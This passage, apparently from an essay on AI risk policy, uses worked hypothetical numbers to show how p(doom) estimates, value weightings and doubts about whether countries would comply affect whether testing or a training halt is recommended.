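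The calculation works only if p is the risk with no new rules. Suppose all the major countries have agreed to a halt and everyone is sure they will keep to it. Noor's overall p(doom) is now 25%. A minister who compares this with the 30% threshold will conclude that the halt is unnecessary and cancel it, which will raise the risk back to 50%.

The thresholds also depend on values. If the government gave great weight to future generations and put the loss at 1,000 units, the threshold for tests would fall to 0.5% and the threshold for a halt to 3%, so Omar would recommend a halt too. This is one reason to doubt the convention that a p(doom) above 10% settles what a person should do about AI. *Varieties of Doom*, whose author used to give a p(doom) of 12%, rejects that convention.

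Noor and Omar might also be wrong about what a halt would achieve. If some countries kept training in secret and a halt reduced the risk by only a tenth, the expected loss under a halt would be 55 on Noor's figures and 19 on Omar's. Both would then recommend tests, although their estimates of the danger would still differ by a factor of five.
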